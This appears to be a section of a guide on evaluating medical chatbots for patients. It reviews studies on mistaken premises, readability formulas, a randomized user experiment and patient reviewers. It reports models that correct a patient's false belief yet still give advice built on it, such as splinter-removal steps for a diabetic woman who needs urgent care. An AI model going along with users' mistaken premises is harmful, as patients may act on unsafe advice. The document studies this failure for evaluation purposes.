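In Consumer Reports' *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?*, the family physician Kisha Davis points out that a chatbot's advice may come from a valid study and still not apply to the person reading it, because the chatbot doesn't know their conditions or family history. Reviewers should fault an answer that recommends a salt substitute and ignores the kidney disease a patient mentioned. If the patient didn't mention it, a good answer would either ask about it or say who should avoid the salt substitute. That exception belongs on the must-have list, because many patients won't know that their kidney disease is relevant.

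#### Mistaken premises

For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit medical forum, each containing a patient's mistaken belief that a clinician had corrected. They put 100 of these to five models and recorded whether each answer corrected a mistaken belief and whether it also gave information based on that belief. GPT-5 corrected a mistaken belief in 88% of its answers, but 73% of its answers still gave information based on one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%.

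In one of the paper's examples, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes asks how to remove a splinter from her red toe. She needs urgent in-person care. GPT-5 warns her about infection, then explains how to inspect the toe and deal with the splinter.

With five retrieved passages, GPT-5's correction rate fell from 88% to 75% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 69%, but both models went along with the mistaken belief less often (67% and 49%). Sambara and colleagues don't explain the fall in corrections. One possible reason is that a search finds passages that match the question as the patient asked it, so a question about storing antibiotics retrieves storage instructions.

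Recognizing a patient's mistaken beliefs doesn't always stop a model from going along with them, either. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of these beliefs, it corrected at least one every time but still went along with them in 60% of its answers.

The older *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no leading model corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in questions from cancer patients. Models helped write the questions to be difficult, so the higher rates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 don't necessarily show progress.

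Physicians in the study by Sambara and colleagues also read ten GPT-5 answers that did correct the patient. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the physicians described such corrections as "drowned out" by the rest. A panel can address this by requiring answers to put urgent warnings and corrections first.

### Longer answers and readability scores

Retrieval can make answers harder to read. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information*, the answers with retrieval were 20% longer, and their average Flesch Reading Ease score was 67.9, against 75.2 without retrieval. This standard measure depends only on the length of sentences and words, and a higher score means easier text:

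score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Reading-ease scores of 60 to 70 are usually interpreted as plain English and 70 to 80 as fairly easy, so both versions were readable. Their US school grade levels, 7.2 and 6.2, did not differ statistically significantly. The longer version's length may be a bigger concern for people who are frightened or unwell, especially as the extra words seem to have added little, judging by the nurses' completeness scores.

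A readability score, like a faithfulness score, can rise when an answer loses something essential. The invented sentence "You can drive after the scan unless you had a sedative" has 11 words and 15 syllables and scores 80. Deleting the exception leaves "You can drive after the scan", which scores 102. A sedated patient who followed the shortened advice could crash. Readability scores are therefore worth comparing only between answers that contain the same must-have statements.

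The formula also doesn't measure whether readers understand the text. PEMAT covers more features of good writing, but raters fill it out without testing any readers.

### What people do after reading the answer

The best evidence about readers comes from a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

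| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Significantly higher than people using the models |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from people using the models |

Command R+ is the most relevant of the three because it retrieved information from the internet before answering. Given the full scenario, it named a relevant condition 90.8% of the time. In conversations with participants, it did so 73.2% of the time, probably in part because people left out important symptoms. Yet under 34.5% of its users put a relevant condition in their final answer. The largest loss therefore came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition, and a faithfulness check can't detect that loss.

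This may be because participants had to choose among the possible conditions the models named. The models named an average of 2.21 per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly more accurate (39%).

The problem lies partly in the models, which gave the right recommendation only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

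The experiment was run in 2024 with models that are now old, and the participants were acting out a scenario. They also had to work out what was wrong, which is harder than following a leaflet about a cast. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would help users make better decisions. Even doctors fail to use good advice. In a randomized part of the NOHARM study, 101 physicians could consult GPT-5.4, and their treatment plans often omitted appropriate recommendations it had made.

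Developers can't avoid the problem by having another model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

A hospital can run a much smaller test, with one question for each critical statement on the must-have list. For the cast, it could ask readers who have the chatbot's answer in front of them, "It is Sunday evening and your fingertips have gone numb. What would you do?" If four out of ten would wait until Monday, the warning needs rewriting, even if it matches the leaflet word for word.

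### What patient reviewers add

In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), German patient organizations wrote the 20 most important questions for each of four rheumatic diseases. Five patients per disease then rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google Search for comprehensibility, empathy and trustworthiness. Five rheumatologists rated the answers for comprehensibility, empathy and medical correctness.

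The patients' ratings added little to the doctors' overall verdict, since both groups most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Agreement was poor both among individual patients (single-rater ICC between 0.07 and 0.20) and among individual doctors (0.11). One patient's score from 1 to 5 is therefore of little use, and even an average measures only whether people feel that they understand. Most of these patients (85%) were confident users of online health information, so they may have found the answers easier to understand than others would.

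For the three diseases with a current European guideline, the guidelines left between 40% and 55% of the patients' questions unanswered. The gaps were largest for questions about daily life, relationships and family planning, at least three quarters of which went unanswered. A chatbot that relies on those guidelines would have to refuse such questions or answer from its training. Clinicians who write test questions from the guidelines would probably never discover these gaps.

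Patient organizations can help most by supplying questions before the clinicians list what each answer must include. Patient reviewers can later read the answers, mark any sentence they find confusing or frightening, and explain in their own words what they would do next. They don't need to judge whether a passage supports a claim. The hospital should include reviewers who read slowly, are new to the language or rarely go online, and show them the answers on a phone if patients will read them that way.
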